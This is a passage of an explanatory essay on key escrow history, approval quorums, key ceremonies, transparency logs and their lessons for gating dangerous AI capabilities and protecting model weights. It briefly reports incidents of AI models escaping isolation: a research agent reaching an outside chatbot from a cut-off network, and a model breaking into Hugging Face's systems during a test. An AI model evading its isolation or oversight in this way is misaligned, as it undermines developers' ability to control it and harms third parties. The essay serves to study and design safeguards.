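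The scheme would lose much of its value if criminals could easily buy encryption without escrow, because the agencies would mostly be storing the keys of people who had no reason to avoid escrow.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a perfect check. It required a special chip when software could increasingly encrypt for almost nothing, and a growing database of keys would have attracted thieves. Many people also distrusted its secret NSA cipher, although outside cryptographers invited by the government to inspect it had found no significant risk of a hidden weakness. AT&T was the only company to make a full product around the system, the Justice Department was the only significant customer, and the chip was defunct by 1996.

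Officials then promoted similar schemes under the name "key recovery", some of which let private companies hold the keys. The officials' main leverage was export control, since American firms needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. By 2000 the government had relaxed those rules and given up on key recovery.

### The experts' case against escrow

Eleven cryptographers and security researchers examined these proposals in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They ignored the differences between designs and looked at the requirements that every design had to meet. Governments wanted access to almost everything that anyone encrypted, at any hour, within about two hours of a request, and without the user's knowledge. Most of the same group wrote *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015)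 when the FBI and the British prime minister asked for access to encrypted phones and messages.

Much of their argument follows from the demand for speed. A key that someone may need within two hours, day or night, has to be kept within easy reach, which makes it easier to steal or misuse. Engineers normally keep their most valuable keys offline or split them among several people, but Abelson and colleagues held in 2015 that rapid access made both precautions impractical. In 1997 they had been slightly less absolute, arguing that splitting a key could reduce the risk but would at least double the cost of holding the keys, and that the machine that put the pieces together would be a new weak point. Threshold decryption now avoids that weak point because it never assembles the key, but enough key holders must still be available at any hour and have time to read the request.

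Escrowed keys must also exist for a long time. Modern messaging systems use a new key for each conversation and then destroy it, a property called forward secrecy, so someone who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Escrow requires a way to recover those messages, and anyone who steals it can read them too. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) adds that many systems use one key both to hide a message and to prove who sent it. Anyone given such a key could forge messages as well as read them.

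Their next concern was complexity. Abelson and colleagues counted more than 800 encryption products and 17,000 American law enforcement agencies in 1997, and by 2015 the products included millions of apps. For every request, staff would have to verify the officer, the court order, the target and the dates, recover the right key, send it securely and keep a record. A mistake at any step could give a key to the wrong person. Even the NSA, perhaps the most skilled cryptographic organisation in the world, built an escrow system that outsiders soon found flaws in. Keeping the access features secret would make them harder to test, and their flaws harder to find.

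Escrow also gathers many people's secrets in one place, which makes that place worth an expensive attack. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) cites the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed employees of many agencies that had relied on one insecure system. It also cites Chinese hackers who broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which Chinese agents the US was watching.

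The people who run the system can abuse it without breaking in. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of about 6,000 people, including judges, politicians and journalists, probably for money. According to the 1997 report, escrow for the police is especially vulnerable to insider abuse because it hides each use from the key's owner, the person otherwise most likely to notice and complain.

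"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) argued that jurisdiction might be the hardest problem. If the FBI can demand access to a messaging app, so can China, even if the developer is British. A German company is unlikely to buy software that lets the US government read its files when it could buy a local product that doesn't. Giving each country its own keys would not solve this, because people carry phones across borders. A global system would need governments that distrust each other to agree on who could access which data.

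The group did accept some kinds of escrow. Many companies keep copies of the keys to their employees' laptops, and Abelson and colleagues say this works "tolerably well" for a business or a well-regulated industry in one country. According to the 1997 report, this is because the people involved usually know each other, nobody needs to hide the recovery from the key's owner, and few businesses need a lost key back within two hours. The dangers the group describes come largely from recovering keys secretly, quickly and on a large scale.

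### Athens and Salt Typhoon

Neither report could cite a failed global escrow system, because nobody had built one. The nearest evidence comes from telephone networks, where the law often requires companies to build in wiretap access for the police.

Someone used these functions to spy on the Greek government in 2004 and 2005. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, draws on hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary inquiry. In early 2003 Vodafone Greece upgraded the computers that connect its calls, and the new Ericsson software included the function that copies calls for the police. Vodafone had not bought the companion program that staff use to enter and manage court-ordered taps. In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software, which turned on the copying function directly and sent the copied calls to phones they controlled.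 They tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy.

The tapping was discovered only because some text messages failed to arrive in January 2005. Vodafone removed the rogue software on 8 March, which probably alerted the intruders, and a later upgrade erased access logs that might have helped identify them. The company was fined €76 million. A Greek decree setting procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, about two years after the equipment became able to intercept calls.

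The Athens case shows that outsiders or insiders can take over an access mechanism even where nobody is using it lawfully. It is weaker evidence against a well-run mechanism, because the missing program would have kept a list of authorised taps, and any active tap not on the list would have looked suspicious. But the intruders also hid their list of numbers from the rest of the system and altered the commands that technicians used to see what was running, so a check by the same compromised machine could well have missed the taps.

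In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several telecommunications companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. A foreign intelligence service can use such information to learn whom the police are investigating, as in the Google case.

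The two agencies did not say that the hackers got in through the interception systems, and the networks had other problems. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reports that the government was warned four years earlier that security weaknesses in the national networks had created a "perilous" situation. Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence that surveillance records attract spies, but it is much less clear whether a network without interception functions would have kept these hackers out.

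### The case for access

The police have a serious argument for access to encrypted communications. Courts can authorise a wiretap when there is good reason to suspect a crime, and Denning and Smid considered such wiretaps essential against organised crime, corruption and terrorism. Unlike a locked door, which only delays a search, strong encryption can defeat it altogether, no matter how good the evidence or how careful the judge. James Comey, then director of the FBI, also argued that designing access from the start would be safer than improvising it after a crime.

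Some earlier warnings that encryption would defeat wiretaps were wrong. In 1992 the FBI predicted that within three years no more than 40 per cent of its wiretaps would be intelligible, and possibly none. Blaze found that only six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the official US figures for 2010 encountered encryption, and it did not stop the police from getting the evidence in any of those cases. But these figures come from before phones encrypted their contents by default and before billions of people used messaging apps whose providers cannot read the messages. They also cover only wiretaps, so they leave out phones that police seize but cannot open.

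Blaze's explanation was that investigators can usually get the information before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted, for example from the suspect's own computer. They often do this by exploiting a flaw in the device. If AI models help manufacturers find and fix such flaws much faster, this may become harder, and the police will have a stronger case for built-in access.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, tried to bring the two sides closer in a 2018 report, *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*. Its committee included Susan Landau, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, and people who had worked in law enforcement and intelligence. They agreed that built-in access weakens security to some degree and that its absence hampers investigations to some degree, but they could not say how large either effect was and recommended neither option. They listed questions for judging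 any proposal, including how well it would work, how it would affect security and privacy, and what it would mean for other countries. The report made it harder to treat either effect as zero, though opponents of access could reasonably answer that the burden of proof lay on whoever wanted to weaken a working system.

### Designs that try to prevent abuse

Several researchers have since taken up the 2015 group's challenge to propose something specific.

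Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, publicised a design in 2018 for giving police access to locked phones. The phone encrypts its own passcode with the manufacturer's public key. An officer who has the phone and a warrant sends the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which decrypts it and sends it back. The phone then freezes permanently, so that nobody can change the evidence and the owner can see that someone has opened it. Because the scheme requires the physical phone, it is of little use for secretly reading millions of people's messages.

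Critics replied that the manufacturer would still hold an enormously valuable key and would have to use it often, for police forces all over the world. The cryptographer Eran Tromer also found a flaw in the procedure that could have led the authorities to unlock a different phone from the one they held. A designer could probably repair that flaw, but it supported the argument about complexity. Before Ozzie published his proposal, *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) had warned that a manufacturer would need a reliable way to recognise thousands of police agencies, and that security flaws in hardware are expensive or impossible to fix once people have bought it.

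In 2018, Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a design that puts more of the protection inside the phone. The phone stores its passcode in a hardware component that releases it only after someone has had continuous physical possession of the phone for a set time, such as three days. An officer also needs a code from the manufacturer that works only for that phone, and the access leaves a trace that the owner can see. The design deliberately rules out quick or secret searches, two of the demands that had made escrow so risky. The manufacturer still has codes to protect, however, and a government that can seize phones at its border can demand those codes. The design also doesn't provide access to messages in transit between phones.

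Matthew Green, another of the 2015 authors, addressed access to messages in a 2021 paper with Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer on what they call abuse-resistant law enforcement access systems. In their designs, a court's warrant must appear in a public record before it can be used to unlock messages, so a stolen key alone is not enough to read them in secret. The record can hide the target's name but lets everyone see how much surveillance is happening. The cryptography also enforces limits that are publicly known in advance, such as a maximum number of targets.

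They found that fairly well-understood cryptographic tools are enough if the warrant comes before the message. Opening messages sent before the warrant existed requires something close to extractable witness encryption, which locks data so that anyone who can produce a certain kind of proof, here a properly recorded warrant, can open it. Nobody knows how to build that in a practical form. Investigators often want those earlier messages because they learn of a crime after it has happened. Somebody must also decide who may issue warrants and what the limits are, which brings back the problem of jurisdiction.

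### European and British proposals since 2025

Governments have continued to seek access to encrypted data. In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap for police access to data. It scheduled a separate technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, to identify lawful ways of reaching encrypted data without weakening security, and planned new decryption tools for Europol, the EU police agency, from 2030. It did not propose a particular mechanism, so there was little to analyze in the technical detail that "Keys Under Doormats" demanded in 2015.

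A separate EU proposal from 2022 would have let authorities order messaging services to search users' messages for child abuse material. Checking messages on the phone before encryption requires no escrowed key, but critics see the same dangers in it as in escrow, because whoever controls the list of forbidden material could expand the list. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version that would let companies continue to search voluntarily but would not require them to. The final text depended on negotiations with the European Parliament.

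Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers secretly order a company to maintain the ability to remove its own encryption, and they used it against Apple in early 2025. The Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the communications regulator require services to use approved technology to look for child abuse material, although ministers said at the time that the regulator would not do so until it was technically feasible.

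These measures have moved away from the Clipper model, in which the state held the keys. Companies must now provide the access and choose the method, so they also have to protect that access.

### What carries over to AI

People on both sides of AI policy debates cite this history. Nvidia, for example, cited the Clipper chip in arguing against remote controls in AI chips. But controlling access to a dangerous AI capability has different requirements from wiretapping, so the experts' arguments apply only where the requirements match.

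The clearest difference is the demand for speed. If 200 organisations each had to renew their approval to use a restricted model once a year, there would be about four decisions a week. Several keyholders could meet, read the applications and keep their shares offline between meetings. Even Clipper's interim system, in which officers carried disks across town, could keep up with that. The 2015 argument that speed rules out split and offline keys would therefore not apply.

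That depends on what needs approval. If the keyholders have to approve every user question, they will face thousands of requests an hour, which only software could answer. A hospital under cyberattack also can't wait for the keyholders' next scheduled meeting. Developers could approve defenders in advance, but a fast route for urgent cases would bring back some of the old risk.

An AI gate doesn't need to be secret from its users either. A company knows when it has applied for access, and the authoriser can publish who received approval and for what purpose. But this openness is a weaker safeguard for AI than for key escrow. Misuse of an escrowed key hurts the key's owner, so an owner who is told about its use has a reason to watch for abuse. If someone wrongly unlocks an AI model, the victims are third parties who will probably never read the list of approvals, so someone else has to watch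 on their behalf.

The gate also has to control only future outputs, since nobody needs to unlock what a model might have said last year. With no store of old secrets to keep accessible, it avoids the part of the problem that Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer found very difficult. If the gate relies on signed approvals, someone who steals a signing key doesn't gain the accumulated secrets of everyone who relied on it, an advantage that Abelson and colleagues identified in 1997.

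Escrow may concentrate risk more for AI than for phone calls. An escrow agency would have held millions of keys, each opening one person's calls. A single key to the weights of a powerful model would unlock everything the model can do, and a foreign intelligence service would spend heavily to get it. If the key is split, an attacker must reach more people, but if the keyholders are few and permanent, their names are not hard to learn.

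Complexity should be easier to control for AI models than for key escrow, because a handful of developers make the most capable models. But Clipper's problems could still recur. One researcher with an official sample found a way around the NSA's design within months because the enforcement point sat in the user's own equipment. Users also ignored Clipper because they could get encryption without it, and a gate on one model will likewise achieve little once a comparable ungated model is available.

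The dispute over jurisdiction in key escrow applies to AI models with few changes. A hospital in Brazil or Germany may need a model whose authoriser is in California and subject to American orders. Its government could reasonably ask for a share of the key or a veto, and other governments would follow. Each new keyholder makes it harder for one country to misuse the key but easier for another to block its use. It is also unclear which governments should qualify. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) raised the same question about escrow and left it unanswered.

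A gate can also be extended to new purposes. Once an authoriser has the staff and software to restrict advanced virology, adding another subject takes little extra work, and some additions would serve a company or a government more than the public. As the Athens case showed, equipment can have a power before anyone has settled the rules for using it. A public, written list of what the gate covers would at least make additions visible.

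The basic moral objection to escrow applies less easily to a gate on AI capabilities. Escrow lets someone else read private conversations, which makes people less secure, and most of those people are not suspected of anything. A gate withholds a tool. If a thief defeats it, the public is roughly where it would have been had the developer released the model to everyone, except that the thief may be the only one with the tool, and defenders may have counted on the gate to give them time. People who cannot get approval do lose something when they need the model to protect themselves, but their conversations remain private.

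This distinction weakens if the gate keeps records of what approved users do. A log of a hospital's requests to a model that finds software flaws could list every weakness the hospital has not yet repaired. Whoever holds the log can read private data, much as an escrow agency could have, and the log is the kind of target that Salt Typhoon reached. A gate avoids most of that danger if it records who used the capability and when but keeps the content encrypted under the user's own key, though auditors then cannot see what the user did.

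## Approval procedures: quorums, key ceremonies, logs and delays

Those who authorise a dangerous AI capability must judge requests, which Clipper's two escrow agencies never had to do. The approval procedure can therefore fail in more ways.

### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group wants to use a restricted model for 30 days to look for flaws in its own patient-record system, and the developer requires three of five authorisers to agree.

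The hospital's security chief files an application that names the people who will use the model, the system they will test and the person who will receive the findings. A case officer at the developer calls the hospital on a number the officer found independently, confirms that the applicant works there and that the hospital controls the system, and writes a summary. The five authorisers read the summary and vote. Once three have approved, software produces a signed permission with the names, the purpose and the two dates, and adds an entry to a log. The enforcement point checks the permission each time someone uses the model and refuses access after day 30. If the hospital dismisses one of the named people in the second week, somebody has to tell the developer, which then revokes the dismissed person's access early.

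The vote gives less protection than it seems to because all five authorisers read the same case officer's summary. If each would wrongly approve one bad application in ten, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least three would approve the same bad application would be about 0.9 per cent. But if impostors fool the officer one time in twenty, and the authorisers then approve what looks like a sound application, the chance of a wrong approval rises to nearly 6 per cent. Two more authorisers with the same summary would barely change that. The Bybit signers had the same problem because they all relied on the same false screen. An extra authoriser would help more if given the original evidence or a separate way of contacting the applicant.

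The log should also include refusals, so that repeated attempts by the same applicant can be connected. If each attempt has a 0.9 per cent chance of success, an applicant who can apply 20 times without anyone connecting the attempts has about a 16 per cent chance of getting through. The log also needs the names of the authorisers who agreed, so that someone can later ask them why.

### The root key ceremony

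The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Its top level is the root zone, a file that directs queries to the servers for .org, .uk and the rest. Since 2010 the root zone has carried digital signatures that let computers detect forged answers. These signatures all depend on one key pair, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, holds the private key through its affiliate PTI. Verisign, which publishes the root zone, signs it with its own working keys, and each quarter PTI must use the root key to sign those working keys.

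The private key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers that sign without releasing the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven Crypto Officers to activate a module. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Unlike in a threshold signature scheme, one device holds the whole key, and the quorum only controls the device's activation.

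The activating credentials stay at the site in safe deposit boxes, and each officer brings a key to one of them, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. Staff then follow a script that IANA has published in advance. A Verisign representative reads out a fingerprint of the signing request as a series of ordinary words, and everyone in the room compares it with what the signing computer displays. The Bybit signers skipped this check. The officers can object during the ceremony, and afterwards they attest to the wider internet community that it was done properly. IANA streams the ceremony live and publishes audit logs and photographs, and independent auditors report on the controls, according to *DNSSEC Information*, its index of these records. The same page listed a 62nd ceremony for 12 August 2026, at which staff would sign the working keys for the last quarter of the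 year and destroy two hardware modules.

The ceremony suits requests whose correct form everyone knows in advance. The officers approve much the same request every three months and can check it by comparing the words of its fingerprint, without deciding whether Verisign deserves a signature. An authoriser reviewing the hospital's application has no such fingerprint to compare.

Lockout has been the more visible danger. On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony was due in El Segundo, California, staff doing routine maintenance found that a failed lock kept them from opening one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the fault did not endanger the contents. According to *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020), Kim Davies, the head of PTI, considered moving the ceremony to the complete replica site in Culpeper, Virginia. PTI briefed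 the outside representatives and agreed on a plan with them instead. Repairs began that Friday, and by Saturday workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock. *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) set the new start a little over three days after the original one.

The delay had little effect because the February ceremony prepares signatures for the quarter that begins in April, which left a margin of about seven weeks. If a gate's permissions ran out on the day of the renewal meeting, a jammed lock would cut off every user at once.

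The pandemic was a more serious test, because travel restrictions in the spring of 2020 threatened to keep most of the seven officers away at the same time. Three are needed, so lockout requires at least five to be unavailable. At the 5 per cent rate used earlier for keyholders, the chance of that is about one in 170,000, but only if absences are independent. *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reported a warning from ICANN's board that outages could start in July, in the worst case, if it could not get enough people into a room.

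The solution formally kept the quorum but weakened it. Four representatives sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN and PTI staff, who acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Staff also produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible. The organisers had considered drilling open three deposit boxes (The Register, 2020), which they evidently could have done because the boxes are in ICANN's own facility. The independent officers are therefore a weaker physical barrier than "three of seven" suggests. They protect the key mainly by making it hard for ICANN to use it secretly without them, since doing so would leave drilled boxes, a missing video or an officer who declined to attest.

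### Missile crews and a code of zeros

A nuclear weapon is supposed to work whenever the president orders it and at no other time. The United States relies on two controls that also appear in designs for AI gates. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical controls, and each of the two people must be able to recognise a wrong step by the other. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps the weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code.

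Enabling and launching a Minuteman III, a land-based missile, are separate steps. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, and a code officer there compares enabling the missile to cocking a pistol. Underground crews of two must then cast what the Air Force calls a launch vote. The code protects against people who have no order from above, and the two-person crew protects against an officer who has the code and acts alone.

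Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, said that the first of these controls had no effect in practice. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had the locks installed on the Minuteman force and regarded them as essential to central control. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Blair's account that the Strategic Air Command in Omaha quietly set all the locks to zeros to get around the safeguard, and that they were still at zero during his service. When Blair told McNamara years later, McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

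The Air Force has denied that a code of eight zeros ever enabled or launched a Minuteman. But the missile's technical manual from June 1973 describes a panel with eight code switches and instructs crews to leave them all at zero under normal conditions. This confirms what Blair remembered seeing on the panel, but it does not prove that the missile would have accepted zeros as the code, since zero could have been just the resting position of the switches. Blair witnessed the procedures first-hand, so his account deserves considerable weight, but the public record does not settle whether eight zeros ever worked as the code.

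If Blair was right, the two-person rule still prevented a lone officer from launching, but the protection against several crew members acting together was gone. His explanation is also plausible. The command that had to guarantee a launch in wartime controlled the settings, and it would have been blamed if a lost code had stopped one. McNamara wanted the lock but apparently never had anyone check that a wrong code would fail. A developer could make the same mistake with an AI gate by letting the team responsible for outages also choose the default credentials.

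Colleagues tend to fail together, which weakens the two-person rule. In July 2008, three members of a launch crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force removed all three from missile duty, docked their pay for two months, and disciplined six more officers, including two squadron commanders. The three had presumably worked the same long shift, so each was least able to watch the others when the others were most likely to fall asleep.

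### Logs that outsiders can check

An ordinary log is only as trustworthy as its operator, who can delete entries. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites, and someone used them to spy on internet users, mostly in Iran. The sites' owners had no way to see which certificates existed in their names. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can add a certificate but nobody can remove one undetected.

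Each log uses hashes as short fingerprints of its entries. Suppose a log has four entries, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs to get *H*(*ab*) and *H*(*cd*), then hashes those two to get a single root, which the operator signs and publishes. A change to any entry changes the root. To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies only the hash of *d* and *H*(*ab*), and anyone with *c* can recompute the root and compare it with the published one. These proofs stay short even for large logs. With a billion entries, a proof needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people, so observers have to compare the roots they receive.

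In September 2015, Google's staff searched the logs and found a certificate for google.com that Symantec, then a large certificate authority, had issued without Google's knowledge. Symantec attributed it to internal testing and dismissed several employees. The certificate's signature was valid, and Google might never have learned of it without the logs. Logs also make the kind of backdating WoSign practised much harder, because the authority does not control the log's timestamp.

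This worked for two reasons. Browsers began to refuse certificates without proof of logging, which Chrome has required of new ones since 2018, so a certificate is useless if the authority skips the log. Every domain owner also has a reason to search the log for their own name. With a log of AI approvals, the enforcement point could likewise reject any approval missing from the log. If entries named the system that the user meant to test, the hospital in the example could look for approvals that someone else had obtained in its name.

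Some approvals have to stay secret for a while because publishing them would defeat their purpose. American courts issue many sealed surveillance orders, often with a gag order on the technology company that carries them out. One judge proposed releasing a cover sheet with basic facts about each case. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) set out to give the public stronger assurance than a cover sheet while revealing less.

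The system has three cryptographic parts. When issuing an order, a judge posts a commitment, which is in effect a fingerprint of the order mixed with a random number. Nobody can read the order from the commitment, and the judge cannot later substitute a different order. The police also post a commitment to what they requested, and the company posts one to what it handed over. They then add zero-knowledge proofs, which let a reader verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. A proof might establish, for instance, that the data a company handed over fell within the dates in the sealed order, without revealing the dates or the target.

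The third part produces statistics. Suppose three courts issued 4, 7 and 2 secret orders and want to publish only the total. Each court splits its number into three random pieces, keeps one and gives one to each of the other two courts.

| | Piece for court A | Piece for court B | Piece for court C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court A (4 orders) | 10 | −9 | 3 |
| Court B (7 orders) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Court C (2 orders) | −5 | 6 | 1 |
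| Published sum | 6 | −1 | 8 |

The three published sums add up to 13, the true total, and no court has disclosed its own number. (Real systems use remainders, as in Shamir's method, so that the pieces reveal nothing about the size of the number.) Frankle and colleagues arranged the computation to follow the hierarchy of the federal courts and found that it ran efficiently at that scale.

A member of the public could thus verify the number of surveillance orders, and that a given order existed on a certain date, has not been altered since, and matched the surveillance carried out. No proof in the system shows whether the judge had good grounds. The log also would not reveal an unlogged search if the police and a company both kept quiet, so it matters that somebody in the chain refuses to act without an entry. The abuse-resistant designs for encrypted messages build that refusal into the cryptography.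 For an AI gate, the same tools could let a developer prove that three authorisers had approved each use of a capability without naming the hospital or revealing its weaknesses.

### Waiting periods, expiry and revocation

A log can help prevent damage only if there is time to read it first. A waiting period between approval and access provides that time, but it adds no protection if nobody reviews the log. If reviewers have a 20 per cent chance each day of spotting a wrongful approval, they will catch about half of such approvals within three days and 79 per cent within a week.

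Delays also hold up urgent, honest requests, such as those from a hospital under attack. Designers usually add an emergency route, which attackers then target. Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project whose users voted on changes, had an emergency route that let a two-thirds majority enact a proposal after a day instead of about a week. In April 2022, someone borrowed enough money to hold that majority for a few seconds, approved their own proposal and drained the project, which lost about $180 million. The proposal had been public for the full day, but nobody had understood it in time.

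The US Air Force's safety rules let a commander depart from a specific rule in an emergency, such as an accident that leaves too few people on duty, but the commander still may not expend a nuclear weapon without an authenticated order. The exception therefore applies only to handling the weapon. An AI developer that approved defenders in advance could similarly limit them to a narrow set of tasks on their own systems and require the full waiting period for anything broader.

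Limits on outgoing data can also create delay. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. Because the files are very large, a thief would need time to move them. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours, and unusual traffic could raise an alarm well before the transfer finished. Legitimate users inside notice little effect from the limits. Anthropic called them preliminary and expected them to become tight enough only over time.

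A permission that expires ends without anyone having to act, but revoking it early works only if the enforcement point checks for the revocation and receives it. For years, browsers that could not reach the server listing revoked certificates commonly went ahead anyway. Browser makers and certificate authorities have turned to shorter lifetimes instead. The maximum for a new certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 47 in March 2029. A credential stolen at a random moment in its life remains useful to the thief for half of that life on average, so the change cuts the average from 100 days to about 24.

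Computers can renew certificates automatically, but people still need time to judge applications. For the 200 organisations imagined earlier, monthly renewal would raise the authorisers' workload from about four decisions a week to about 46. They would probably start to approve renewals without reading them. The shorter term would then protect against stolen credentials but not against an organisation that had changed its purpose.

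OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built for its own research computers, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The system fails closed, so output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the machines reuse the result of their last permission check for a short time before checking again.

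Deciding to stop a training run can take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent in training exploited a faulty setting to send questions to an outside chatbot from a network that was supposed to be cut off. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. A week after the incident, it proposed that training runs pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. A run would then stop without waiting for a human decision, which would still be needed to restart it, when a delay does less harm.

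### Who approves inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe internal gates, on access to the weights and on a model's progress towards release.

Anthropic employees who need access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a written or spoken justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic announced this procedure in May 2025 as one of more than 100 new security controls. It calls the second authorisation "peer review", which suggests that a colleague gives it. The stated aim is to make it less likely that an intruder who takes over one account can reach the weights.

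The same report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its security standard is meant to withstand. It defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the people who use the two-person procedure, so Anthropic did not claim that the procedure would stop a determined insider, let alone two acting together. Outside firms have audited the design of the controls, and the company says their suggestions improved it, but the firms don't take part in individual approvals.

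OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) likewise lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. It does not specify the number of approvers or their positions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI tightened its requirements after an incident in July, when one of its research models escaped isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

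In the research stage, the model runs in isolation because OpenAI does not yet trust its training to make the model behave. In the next stage, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before this stage, staff test whether the model tries to get around restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. They also switch on the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. Release requires a wider set of tests, including outside testing for the most capable models, and a review of any alarms from the period of staff use. According to 日本時事新聞, staff use is the step OpenAI regards as a major change in risk, because a misbehaving model could then affect the systems that OpenAI uses to build and run its models.

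Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group made up of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees those decisions. In November 2026 the company described a similar arrangement, in which the advisory group may examine the decision at each stage.

Training runs may get a stricter rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that no large run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, should continue without a structured safety document. Several senior managers, such as a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the document, and any one of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). With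 those three reviewers, this is equivalent to a 3-of-3 rule for keys. Such a rule is a poor choice for keys that someone might lose, but here a missing approval only delays training. However, all three reviewers work for the same chief executive and, in most cases, own shares whose value depends on the next model. OpenAI also wants the managers in charge of a run to answer for its safety in their performance reviews, which might partly offset this conflict of interest.

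The closest thing to an outside authoriser is the Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in September 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Its power to block a release is less clear. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. In its own frameworks, OpenAI describes the committee's role as oversight. A committee that can halt a release but whose approval isn't required is a weaker check than an authoriser, because the release goes ahead if the committee does nothing.

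People outside OpenAI test its models, advise it and publish their findings. The company's governance framework allows it to ask independent experts for opinions but does not require it to. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, brings in Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Even with full access, these assessors would be more like witnesses than keyholders. The root key's Crypto Officers are both, since they attest to the ceremony and three of them supply the keys that open the boxes, and ICANN cannot run a normal ceremony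 if too few of them attend.

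## Releasing keys only to verified hardware

A committee that approves a request has no control over the machine that then runs the model. Suppose the hospital group wants the restricted model on its own servers because its patient records may not leave the building. The developer can send the weights together with the filters and logging it requires, but the hospital's administrators, or an intruder with an administrator's password, could switch these off, and a divided key would not prevent that.

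Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Attestation is a chip's signed statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running. With both, a keyholder can check a remote machine before giving it a key, and give the key to that machine alone.

### How attestation works

At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a private signing key into each chip, where no software can read it, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can later confirm that a signature came from one of its chips.

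When the server starts, it builds up a fingerprint of everything it loads, called a measurement. Before each piece of software runs, the hardware hashes it together with the measurement so far:

*m*₁ = H(0, firmware), *m*₂ = H(*m*₁, operating system), *m*₃ = H(*m*₂, model program)

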